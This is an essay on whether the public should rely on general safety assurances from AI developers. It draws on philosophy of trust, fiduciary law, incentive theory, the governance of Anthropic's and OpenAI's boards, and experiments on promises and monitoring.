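Shemmer also assumes that the trusted person cannot contact the truster. A babysitter may have to guess what the parents want if they don't answer the phone, but a developer with a week to spare can ask a regulator or publish the problem and invite comments. So even if his standard is right, it gives developers less freedom than it gives babysitters. Developers should use their own judgment when a decision can't wait, or when the people they could ask would prefer them to decide.

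### Open-ended duties in law and economics

Courts have dealt with such duties for centuries. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person's benefit, without a list of required acts. A dying parent may leave money with a trustee to manage for the children, although nobody can say which investments will be sensible in twenty years. Shemmer points out that the trustee must serve the children's interests rather than the parent's. He thinks his standard explains this too, because the parent wanted the trustee to put the children first.

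In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him hand over the new lease and its profits to the child, even though the child could not have renewed the lease. Courts can also remove disloyal trustees and cancel transactions in which the trustees had a personal interest.

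Fiduciary law is good evidence that trust does not require specific commitments. A trustee does not have to promise any particular investment, because a judge can later examine the records and decide whether he acted loyally. This review makes his conduct at least partly verifiable, even though his duty remains general.

But a general assurance from a developer normally lacks this support. Company directors owe their fiduciary duties mainly to the company, not to everyone its products might affect. A court can review a breach only after someone discovers it, and it can't retrieve a dangerous model that criminals have already copied the way it can return a lease. The legal comparison best supports accepting a general assurance when an independent body can examine the decision in time to reverse it.

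Economists who study incomplete contracts instead argue that people accept gaps because they cannot foresee everything and because writing down what they can foresee is expensive. People may also leave out a clause that would depend on facts no court could establish. For example, a company might agree to share "all important safety knowledge" with a partner, although no judge could tell what its engineers knew.

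Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract leaves something unsettled, it matters who has the right to decide it. This right usually belongs to the owner of the asset. A developer owns its models, so by default it decides whatever its own promises leave open. The theory explains why a sensible person might sign an incomplete contract, but it does not show that they should trust the other side to fill the gaps kindly. Such theories generally assume that each side will use its rights for its own benefit. If that is true of developers, the public should care less about the wording of an assurance than about who has the power to decide and whether anyone can overrule them.

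### What could justify believing a general assurance?

Since the words alone prove little, anyone who believes a general assurance needs other evidence about whoever gave it.

Part of this is evidence of competence. Baier retells a John Updike story in which a father persuades his small son to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool, sincerely promises to catch him, and misses. The boy goes on trusting him, and Baier finds this understandable because incompetence is easier to fix than ill will. A sincere developer that doesn't understand its models is in much the same position as the father, but Baier's reason is less comforting when the first mistake could leave no chance to fix anything.

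Outsiders could learn something about a developer's competence by comparing its predictions with what happened. If a company publishes forecasts of what each new model will be able to do, and is right several times in a row, it probably understands what it is building. This would not show that it also understands electricity grids or the labour market, so people would need other reasons to trust its judgment on those subjects.

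Past conduct is better evidence of a developer's motives if the developer gave something up. As an illustration, suppose that a safety test gives an ambiguous result the week before a lucrative release, and no rule says what to do. Suppose also that 60 percent of trustworthy developers would delay the release, compared with 10 percent of untrustworthy ones, who might do it for the publicity. Someone who began with a 50 percent probability that the developer was trustworthy should raise it to about 86 percent after a delay. If the developer goes ahead, the probability should fall only to about 31 percent, because 40 percent of trustworthy developers would have done the same.

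A developer gives this evidence only when it has discretion. If a rule had required the delay, most untrustworthy developers would have delayed too, so the observer would have learned little about how the company behaves when no rule applies. Never giving a developer discretion therefore makes it harder to find out whether it can be trusted with it. It makes sense to give discretion first on matters where a bad decision would do little harm.

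But outsiders can use this evidence only if they know what the decision was and what the company gave up by making it. A company could announce that it had delayed a model for safety reasons when the model was simply late. This is one reason for developers to be open about their reasoning. Hinchman's account of trust in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* gives another. He thinks people can trust someone without positive evidence of reliability, provided they are alert to evidence of unreliability and would stop trusting if they came across any. Applied to a company, this works only if bad news can reach the public, because people can't withdraw their trust over something the company has successfully covered up.

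Openness also matters when a developer has good reason to depart from a specific promise. Hinchman regards promises as the purest kind of assurance, whereas Baier considers them a peculiar kind. But he also thinks people can remain faithful to a promise without doing what they promised, because keeping faith includes concern for the needs the promise was meant to serve. Suppose a developer has promised to publish all its test results, and one page contains instructions for making a pathogen. If the developer withholds that page, it disappoints those who expected everything, but it hasn't betrayed them. To outsiders, this looks the same as hiding an embarrassing result. The developer can show that it had good reason to withhold the page by letting an independent expert read it.

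Baier tests trust by asking whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on, which bears on how open a developer needs to be. If a husband relies on his wife's fear of him to make her follow his wishes, she will tend to follow them less once she discovers this. If colleagues rely on each other's professional pride, finding out will probably strengthen that pride. A developer might pass this test if it relies on the public's patience while it investigates a problem, but it would fail if it relies on people not reading the appendix of its safety report.

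People can accept a general assurance and still check. Baier thinks it would be insulting to visit a babysitter unannounced, but sensible to arrange to phone a new one during the evening. She also accepts that we combine trust in officials with occasional audits and the threat of dismissal. A developer that has asked people to trust its judgment has little reason to complain if outsiders occasionally ask to see how it used that judgment.

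### Can a company be trustworthy?

All these examples involve people, and a company has no feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in institutions only if such trust shares important features with trust between people. Katherine Hawley doubted that it does. According to Bennett, she argued that apparent anger at an organisation is really anger at some of its members or at wider social structures. She also thought that an organisation's internal mechanisms produce its statements, so it does not choose its words as a person does.

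Bennett concedes that it is at least debatable whether resentment towards BP over the Deepwater Horizon disaster makes sense. BP's negligence killed 11 workers, but it might have come from incompetence or cost-cutting rather than contempt for anybody. He replies to Hawley that trust does not depend on resentment. He thinks people can trust an organisation as long as it can make commitments, work out what they require and act on them, and respond to reasons that others give it. Companies make commitments whenever they sign contracts, and members of a trade union can sometimes argue it into a better strategy.

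He also denies that trust in an organisation is just trust in its members. People can remain confident in an institution after its staff have changed, or without knowing who the staff are. They can also think highly of everyone who works there and still expect the bureaucracy to prevent the staff from succeeding.

This answer seems enough to show that the idea of trusting a company is coherent, but it makes the evidence harder to collect. The public doesn't learn much from hearing that a developer's researchers care about safety, because those researchers may have no power to stop a release. It would be more useful to know who can stop one, whether anyone has, and what happened to that person afterwards. A founder's sacrifices are also weaker evidence about the company once the founder has left, unless the company has kept the procedures and habits that led to those sacrifices.

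Bennett's distinction also shows when people need not trust a company. Someone who disapproved of the profit motive in medicine could still rely on drug companies to develop a Covid vaccine quickly because the companies expected to make money from it. This works as long as what is profitable also serves the public interest. A general assurance is supposed to cover cases where it does not.

### Whose wishes count?

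Shemmer's standard works well for Limor, who is one person and wants a package delivered. But members of the public have conflicting interests, so there may be no answer to what the public would have wanted.

Someone can have an open-ended duty to people whose interests conflict. Trustees often manage property for one person who receives the income for life and another who will inherit the capital. The first may prefer investments that produce high income now, while the second may prefer growth. The law requires the trustee to be fair to both. Baier's university administrators also have to disappoint some departments, and she expects them to listen to those affected and then decide in light of the university's mission.

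In both cases, though, the duty has a stated purpose. The trust document names the beneficiaries and what each will receive, and the university has a mission that its members can cite against the administrators. A developer that assures "humanity" of its good intentions includes everyone but doesn't say whose interests come first, so it can defend almost any decision by pointing to the people who gain from it. It is likely to know the wishes of its investors and paying customers best, and it may come to treat those wishes as the public's.

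Shemmer's remarks about friendship make this worse. He thinks that his standard always settles what a trustworthy person should do, but that it can be very hard to find out what that is. The trusted person therefore has discretion, because many different beliefs about what the truster would have wanted are reasonable. Friends face less of this uncertainty because they know each other well. A developer and the public are strangers, so the developer can plausibly claim that people would have wanted any of a wide range of decisions.

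The best reply is to restrict the assurance to matters on which people's wishes largely agree. Hardly anyone wants a preventable blackout, or wants a developer to conceal a danger from those who could deal with it. On these matters, an observer can say that a developer has violated a general assurance, even if the assurance names no specific act. It gives much less guidance on how quickly society should automate jobs. A developer can't settle that question by consulting its own idea of what the public wants, and elected governments have a better claim to decide it.

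### A clean record and a single catastrophe

Suppose a developer is competent and open, has made significant sacrifices for safety, and has made 30 major release decisions without a disaster. Someone who fears a catastrophe might reasonably ask how much this record shows.

Let q be the probability of disaster on each occasion, and suppose that the occasions are independent. The chance of n occasions without a disaster is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest value of q that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance equal to 5 percent:

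(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

After 30 clean decisions, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is still about 10 percent. To show the 0.999 reliability needed when the stakes are very lopsided, the developer would need about 3,000 clean decisions, which would take 250 years at one a month.

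A defender of general assurances can say that we trust a friend to refuse a bribe without having watched her refuse 3,000 of them, because we know something about why she refuses. Knowing a developer's motives and procedures can likewise support more confidence than its record of releases does. But we know this about friends because we have seen them in many situations and know a great deal about people in general. Nobody has comparable experience of companies deciding whether to release systems that might be catastrophically dangerous.

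A developer can get better evidence by testing safeguards separately. Suppose a disaster requires two independent safeguards to fail at once, and each fails no more than once in 32 trials. Both would then fail together no more than about once in a thousand. By the same formula, establishing that rate takes only about 96 trials of each safeguard without a failure, and the developer can run these as drills in which failure harms nobody. For example, it could plant a fake warning sign to see whether staff report it, and separately practise shutting down a model. The calculation doesn't hold if the same executive, under the same commercial pressure, can override both safeguards.

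This is a good way to justify more confidence, but it requires outsiders to be able to check named safeguards, which is what advocates of specific commitments already wanted. A general assurance cannot replace that evidence for decisions that could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. It is easier to justify when the truster can tolerate being wrong one time in ten and somebody can reverse the mistake. In that case, thirty good decisions are a respectable record, and if the developer has explained them honestly, people have a reason to let it make the next one.

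## The case for relying on incentives and law instead of promises

A depositor leaves her money in a bank because inspectors examine its books, the state insures her deposit, and the bank would lose its customers if it stopped paying out. She rarely reads its mission statement. Some people think the public should treat AI developers the same way and give little weight to their promises. To predict what a developer will do, they would ask what it stands to gain or lose and who can stop it.

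Outsiders can often learn more about a company's incentives than about its motives. They can read its accounts and the laws that apply to it, but they have to guess how much its executives care about strangers.

### Encapsulated interest

Russell Hardin built a theory of trust on this idea. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a lieutenant colonel who looks after army money. For years, after each audit, the colonel lends the money to a merchant, Trifonov, who trades with it and returns it with interest. When the colonel is about to lose his command, he asks for the latest loan back, and Trifonov denies ever having received any money from him.

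Trifonov had kept his word for as long as he wanted more loans. In Hardin's terms, his interest encapsulated the colonel's, because he had to satisfy the colonel to keep the relationship going. Hardin thinks trust requires more than coinciding interests. For example, oncoming drivers keep to their side of the road to save their own lives, whoever is coming the other way.

A simple model shows when this kind of interest is strong enough. Let b be what the trusted party earns from each round of cooperation, c what it would gain from a single betrayal, and δ the chance that each round will be followed by another. If a betrayal ends the relationship, keeping faith is worth b + δb + δ²b and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − δ). It therefore pays to keep faith only if

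b/(1 − δ) > c.

If b is 1 and δ is 0.9, a betrayal has to be worth more than 10 to be tempting. If δ falls to 0.5, it only has to be worth more than 2. When the colonel lost his command, δ fell to zero, and the borrower stood to gain by keeping the whole loan.

A developer whose customers renew their subscriptions every month has a good reason not to cheat them for a small gain. But it might still risk their safety to reach a huge market before a rival does.

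The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to Hardin's encapsulated interest theory of trust. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. Hardin's theory counts him as trustworthy because he wants the relationship to continue, but the women would disagree if they knew his reason. The entry concludes that encapsulated interest seems to describe only reliability.

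Someone who wants to rely on incentives can accept this, since a reliable developer may be all the public needs. But the employer in the example has a reason to respect only those interests whose neglect would make the women leave, and he can ignore any they don't know he is neglecting. Similarly, a chatbot company that wants to keep its users has a reason to answer their questions well, but much less reason to avoid making them dependent on the chatbot, especially if they don't notice.

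### Trust and confidence in incentives

Toshio and Midori Yamagishi would not call this trust either. In *Trust and Commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), they reserved that word for expectations based on another person's character and intentions. They called confidence based on the other person's incentives "assurance", a different sense of the word from the assurances developers give. Toshio Yamagishi later illustrated the difference with an imaginary machine that makes its wearer swallow a thousand needles whenever he lies. People who know about the machine can believe the wearer without having any opinion about his honesty.

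The Yamagishis used the distinction to help explain why American survey respondents expressed more trust in people in general than Japanese respondents did, despite Japan's reputation for loyal, long-lasting relationships. They suggested that such relationships give people confidence in their partners' incentives, so people have less need to judge strangers' characters.

This kind of confidence lasts only as long as the incentives do. If a new government dismissed the inspectors, a developer's good record under inspection would be weak evidence of how it would behave without them.

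In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that people regularly confuse trust in a friend with trust in a service when they deal with companies. Someone who needs a package delivered across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. She trusts the friend because she knows him, but she trusts the post office because laws and technology make it predictable. Schneier thinks companies encourage customers to see them as friends when they are only services, and that they are "precisely as immoral as the law and their reputations let them get away ...".

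Schneier expects AI to make the confusion worse. A chatbot that talks like a friend may recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the chatbot's developer. He concludes that governments have to make developers trustworthy, through transparency laws and penalties large enough to deter them. He also wants fiduciary duties for those who handle personal data, so he doesn't expect the law to list every permitted act.

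Schneier's description of companies is too simple. If they were all exactly as immoral as the law and their reputations allowed, rivals with the same reputation under the same law would behave alike, whatever their managers cared about. But his advice doesn't depend on that description. A customer who can't tell which companies behave better than they have to is safer relying only on what the law and their reputations require.

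### Giving others the power to stop you

A powerful person can sometimes make a promise believable by giving up the ability to break it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast described the classic example in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings of England needed loans, but lenders had reason to fear them because the kings forced subjects to lend, repaid late or not at all, and dismissed judges who ruled against them. In 1672, Charles II stopped paying much of what he owed.

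After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could not raise taxes or suspend laws without Parliament's consent. Parliament could also examine how the Crown spent its money, and judges became harder to dismiss. Parliament had removed two kings within fifty years, so the threat of removing another was credible. According to North and Weingast, government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The Crown could borrow more because it had less power to break its agreements with lenders. Interest rates on government debt later fell, so lenders apparently thought the loans had become safer.

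Historians dispute how quickly this worked. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in a 2006 study that British government borrowing costs remained high and volatile for decades after the revolution, and that wars strongly affected them. Lenders may have needed to see the new constitution survive a few crises before they trusted it.

The logic applies to AI developers whatever the exact dates. A developer that says "we will stop if it becomes dangerous" is in the same position as Charles II when he promised to repay. It could make its promise believable by giving someone else the power to stop it, but only if that person would want to use the power and the developer couldn't take it back. Parliament met the first condition because many of its members had lent money to the Crown or had friends who had. It met the second because it controlled taxes, which the Crown could not do without.

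### Distrust as the default

In his essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, David Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He admitted that it seemed strange for a maxim to be true in politics when most people are not in fact knaves. He explained that people behave worse in groups. A sense of honour restrains individuals, but party members can count on their party's approval for whatever advances its cause. An engineer who would never endanger a neighbour might likewise help to rush out a risky model if all their colleagues approved.

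Hardin, in *Liberal Distrust* (2002), traced distrust of officials through the liberal tradition and thought it fit his own theory, in which citizens can trust an official only if they know that the official has an interest in taking their interests seriously. Citizens rarely know this about officials they have never met, so good institutions should work without their trust. The same reasoning applies to executives at a frontier AI developer.

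Meena Krishnamurthy argues that distrust can also be valuable for democracy. In *(White) Tyranny and the Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015), she defines distrust as a confident belief that others will not act as justice requires. Her main example is Martin Luther King Jr., who came to distrust white moderates because they said they shared his goals but kept telling him to wait. If he had kept trusting them, he might have waited. Instead, he turned to direct action, which pressured people who would not have acted otherwise.

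King had years of evidence about the moderates. His example supports distrusting a developer that keeps asking for patience and never delivers, but not a developer about which people know nothing. Hume's maxim doesn't support that either, because it is advice about designing institutions. Just as people can lock their doors without believing their neighbours are thieves, a legislator can write strict rules for every developer while thinking most of them are decent, because the rules have to work for the worst one.

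### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Someone who relies on incentives would set this statement aside and ask who could stop Anthropic if it did bend.

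Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's main answer, a trust with five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They are meant to ensure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' interests against its mission and the interests of those its conduct affects.

The Trust's power comes from a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors. It started with one seat out of five. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority, and by the time the shares were listed, the Trust could elect four out of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust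 Fire The CEO?*. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a launch, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them with others willing to overrule management.

The trustees' access to information is also limited. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the terms as the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees can request whatever they reasonably need, but the company may withhold some information, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality.

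Under version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of the company's reports on the risks of its models, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. This helps with the information problem, because trustees who have never built a model can ask for advice from people the company did not pick alone. But these powers come from a policy that Anthropic often rewrites, and version 3.3 followed within a month. The powers would be harder to withdraw if they were in the company's charter.

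Morley and colleagues explain that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust itself without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against them. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, published by AI Lab Watch, gives the thresholds that were in the charter before the company went public. From November 2025, a change to the Trust's stock needed approval from three-quarters of the board, plus either 85 percent of stockholders' votes or a combination of large majorities among the founders and different groups of investors. On a board of five, that means four directors, so at least two of the three chosen by the Trust would have had to agree. This was strong protection, but AI Lab Watch noted that the separate Trust Agreement, which could contain other ways around the trustees, was not public.

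The listing gave the founders a new source of power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. The share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, the people the Trust is supposed to restrain can remove that restraint if enough of them agree.

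The structure protects the founders from outside investors, which could help them turn down profits for the sake of safety, but investors sometimes push for more caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta spent years pushing back against activist shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve them. Anthropic's structure has also weakened one ordinary safeguard. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts the company from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

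Morley and colleagues say that if the trustees neglect their duties, the company or groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the Trust, but they do not list the public. Delaware law likewise lets stockholders, but not the public, sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose.

There is no publicly known case of the Trust stopping Anthropic from doing something profitable. The Trust may still have influence, since executives may drop plans they expect the trustees to object to, but nobody outside the company can tell this apart from a Trust that never objects. thezvi thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its membership gives this some support. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an organisation for research on AI alignment. In October 2026, one seat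 was empty and Lichtenberg listed four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

### OpenAI's board and recapitalisation

OpenAI's board did use its power, but could not enforce its decision. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its board stayed in charge when OpenAI created a company to raise money. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at around $86 billion. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

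No investor or employee had the legal right to overrule OpenAI's directors. But staff could take their skills to Microsoft, and the board had nothing to withhold from them comparable to the taxes that Parliament could refuse the Crown. An outsider who had read only the company's legal documents would have badly overestimated the board's power.

After an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust between him and the directors, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode shows how hard it was for the board to remove a popular chief executive, but not whether the board could have delayed a single model, which would have cost the employees much less.

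State officials had more success. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who make sure that charities use their assets for charitable purposes, examined the plan. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Former employees and civic groups had also objected, and Elon Musk was suing, so the officials may not deserve all the credit. Even so, OpenAI had given up a plan it thought would help it raise money, and the officials could have gone to court if it hadn't.

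The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's revised restructuring plan to go ahead in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The deal also removed the limits on investors' profits. In return, OpenAI agreed that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general of major changes in governance.

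These terms have an important advantage over Anthropic's Trust because public officials can enforce them. But at the time of the agreement, everyone on the Foundation's board except the chair of the safety committee also sat on the company's board, so directors who had approved a launch for the company would have been supervising themselves. Delaware asked that, within a year, a second Foundation director not sit on the company's board.

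By the time the officials approved the plan, nobody had reported the safety committee stopping a release. OpenAI holding back a model would be evidence of the committee's power only if the committee had overruled executives who wanted to release it.

### Where incentives fail

Even an effective structure may not help people whom the company can ignore without consequence. Anthropic's explanation for creating the Trust notes that customers, workers and suppliers can often negotiate terms that reflect what a deal costs them. Members of the general public have no contract with the company and can't charge it for the harm they suffer. Encapsulated interest doesn't protect them either, because a developer that wants its customers to return has no similar reason to care about someone who has never used its products but loses her savings to a criminal who used them. The English constitution of 1688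 had the same limitation. Parliament protected lenders because they had friends there, but it had few reasons to protect the landless.

The law can give such people leverage by making companies pay for the harm they cause. This works well for modest harms but less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, based on its outstanding shares. Suppose a launch by a company of that size carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $11 trillion. The expected harm is $110 billion, but the company can lose at most its $1.1 trillion value, so its expected loss is only $11 billion. If a $20 billion precaution would remove the risk, society would be better off with it, but the shareholders would be better off without it. A law that requires the precaution in advance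 avoids this problem, as long as legislators know what to require.

Competition weakens a company's incentive to be trustworthy. In the model of encapsulated interest, a race raises c, because whoever launches first may capture the market, and lowers δ, because a company that falls behind may not survive to benefit from its reputation. Competitive pressure can also lead a company to abandon its own constraints, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping its commitment to pause. thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems help build better ones.

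Anthropic's finances also create pressure to launch quickly. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Its cash can cover what is due in the next twelve months, but after that it needs to sell a great deal more AI. The founders can outvote any shareholder who demands a faster launch, but the company would still have to pay for these commitments.

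A law that applied to every developer would ease this pressure, since no company would fall behind its rivals by obeying it. That is a good reason to prefer law to a structure that a single company designs for itself. But the companies have a strong incentive to influence the law, and Schneier lists lobbying among the things corporations regularly do.

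## Whether promises and monitoring change behaviour: experiments and industry programmes

If people acted only on their incentives, an unenforceable promise would change nothing, because anyone who meant to cheat would promise and then cheat anyway. Defenders of the strict view expect promises to help only when they commit someone to a specific act and outsiders can check whether it was done. People who accept general assurances expect many parties to behave well unchecked, and some fear that checking makes behaviour worse. Economists have tested parts of these predictions in experiments with students playing for small sums, and the chemical industry has tried voluntary promises on a much larger scale.

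### Promises that nobody could enforce

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) ran a trust game with students in Santa Barbara. One player, the truster, could end the game immediately, leaving both players with $5, or let a partner decide the outcome. The partner could take $14 and leave the truster nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, in which case the truster got $12 unless it came up 1. Rolling cost the partner $4 and gave the truster $10 on average. Each pair played once, and a truster who got nothing couldn't tell whether the partner had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

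In some sessions the partner could first write the truster a message. Allowing messages raised the share of partners who rolled from 44 percent (20 of 45) to 67 percent (28 of 42). In a second version, where ending the game paid each player $7, messages raised the share from 25 to 49 percent. The table separates partners who wrote that they would roll from those who wrote something else or nothing. Its second column applies Coleman's rule. A truster who gives up a certain $5 for a chance of $10 could gain or lose $5, so the partner has to be more than 50 percent likely to roll for the truster to expect a gain.

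| Payoff from ending the game | Chance of rolling needed to justify trust | Rolled, no messages allowed | Rolled after promising | Rolled without promising, messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | 44% | 75% | 56% |
| $7 | 70% | 25% | 83% | 16% |

In both versions, people whose partner had made a promise earned more on average by trusting than by not trusting. This result counts against the strict view, because the promise was free and the truster could not reliably check it. It also counts against relying on incentives alone, since most promisers gave up $4 for someone who could neither reward nor punish them. But a promise kept 83 percent of the time would not justify trust where the possible loss is nine times the gain.

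Partners chose whether to promise, so those who did may have been more cooperative to begin with, but this can't fully explain the result. If promises had only revealed who was already going to roll, allowing messages would not have changed the overall share of partners who rolled, yet it rose from 34 to 57 percent across the two versions. When trusters wrote the messages instead, 39 percent of partners rolled, no more than without messages, so being asked to behave well did not have the same effect as making a promise.

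*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested whether the students kept their promises because they wanted to impress the experimenters. It repeated the game under a double-blind procedure, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

### Whose promise is it?

Charness and Dufwenberg thought that people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested this against a simpler idea, that people care about keeping their word.

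He had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs before they knew which of them would decide whether to roll. He then gave half of the deciders a new recipient. The deciders knew about the switch and could read what the new recipient's previous partner had written, but the recipients didn't know whether they had been switched. Recipients who had been promised a roll therefore expected one just as much when their decider wasn't the person who had made the promise.

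Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73 percent of the time for the person they had promised. They rolled 54 percent of the time for someone who had received the same promise from another student, although they thought this person's expectations were about as high. Vanberg switched partners at random, so a difference in character between promisers and others can't explain the gap.

In *Promises as Commitments* (2012), Ismayilov and Potters replaced half of the messages with an empty sheet of paper. People who had written a promise behaved better than those who hadn't, even if nobody received it. Expectations may also matter. In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Ederer and Stremitzer varied how strongly promisers believed the other person was counting on them, and this affected how the promisers behaved.

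Vanberg's result is a problem for companies, which often outlast the people who make their promises. A new chief executive who inherits a predecessor's promises is a little like a student paired with a recipient to whom someone else had made a promise. The comparison is imperfect, because the executive runs the company that made the promise, while the student had no connection with the person who made it. Still, it is worth finding out whether a developer's current leaders have personally adopted its commitments.

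### Ready-made promises and vague statements

Charness and Dufwenberg (2010), in *Bare promises*, repeated their game but replaced the free-form messages with a prewritten promise. If people keep promises because they hate having said something false, a prewritten promise should work as well as one in their own words. They found only limited support for this idea and for their own theory about guilt. A promise may therefore work partly because someone took trouble over it or addressed it to a particular person. A one-page accord signed by six companies looks more like the prewritten promise.

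None of this evidence directly compares a specific promise with a general assurance. The 2006 data come fairly close, because some partners who didn't promise wrote friendly messages without saying what they would do. Over both versions, 79 percent of the partners who promised rolled, against 33 percent of those who didn't. But the second group also included people who wrote nothing, and all the partners chose what to write. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to write either "I will roll" or "you can count on me".

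Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, studied vagueness about facts instead. In their game, 96 students in Tilburg played 21 rounds in changing pairs. One player, the leader, knew whether a joint project had a low, middling or high value, decided whether to contribute, and sent a message about the value. The other player, the follower, then decided whether to contribute. If the value was middling, both did better when both contributed than when neither did, but each could gain by leaving the contribution to the other. A leader who wanted a middling project to go ahead therefore had a reason to overstate its value.

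When the leaders had to name a single value, they lied in more than 70 percent of the rounds in which the value was middling. In 43 percent of those rounds, they contributed and called the value high. When they could also be vague, the share of rounds in which they did this fell to 18 percent, and many of them said "middling or high" or sent a blank message.

The vague messages were informative, because leaders with good news had no reason to send them. When the value was high, about three-quarters of leaders contributed and said so. If a leader contributed and said "high", the chance that the value was high was 79 percent. After a blank message it was 37 percent, and after "middling or high" it was only 7 percent, though leaders used that message too rarely for the figure to be precise. Followers should have become suspicious of the vague messages, but they contributed after 71 percent of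 the "middling or high" messages and 79 percent of the blank ones, which was not significantly less often than after "high" (87 percent).

If every developer gives a general assurance, hearing one should not change anyone's opinion. But if a developer could easily say how a model did in a particular test, and says only that it takes safety seriously, people should therefore trust it less than before. They should also expect to be bad at noticing this. The inference is weaker for developers than for leaders in the game, who always knew the exact value. A developer may be vague because it doesn't know how dangerous its model is.

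In a related experiment, Serra-Garcia and colleagues had both players choose at the same time, and compared leaders who talked about the project's value with leaders who talked about their own contribution. Leaders who talked about the value tended to persuade the other player to contribute while holding back their own contribution. Those who had to talk about their own contribution contributed significantly more. This gives some support for asking developers what they will do, as well as how safe they think their models are.

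### Does control make people do less?

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) provides the best-known evidence that checks can backfire. In its game, one student (the agent) had 120 points and could give some to another (the principal), who received double what the agent gave. The principal could leave the agent free to choose any amount or impose a minimum. If agents were purely selfish, they would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so imposing a minimum would always help the principal.

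Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum gift. With a minimum of 5, the average gift fell from about 25 points to 12. With a minimum of 10, it fell from 23 to between 17 and 18. With a minimum of 20, it hardly changed, because the rule raised the smallest gifts by about as much as resentment lowered the others. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. On these figures, a low minimum was the worst policy because it offended agents but required little of them.

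Whether control pays depends on how many people it restrains and how many it annoys. Suppose that a share s of agents would otherwise give nothing, and that the rest give comfortably more than the minimum m but cut their gifts by d if the principal imposes it. The average gift then rises if

sm > (1 − s)d.

With a minimum of 10 and a cut of 5, control is worthwhile only if more than a third of agents are selfish. With a cut of 1, that threshold falls to one in eleven.

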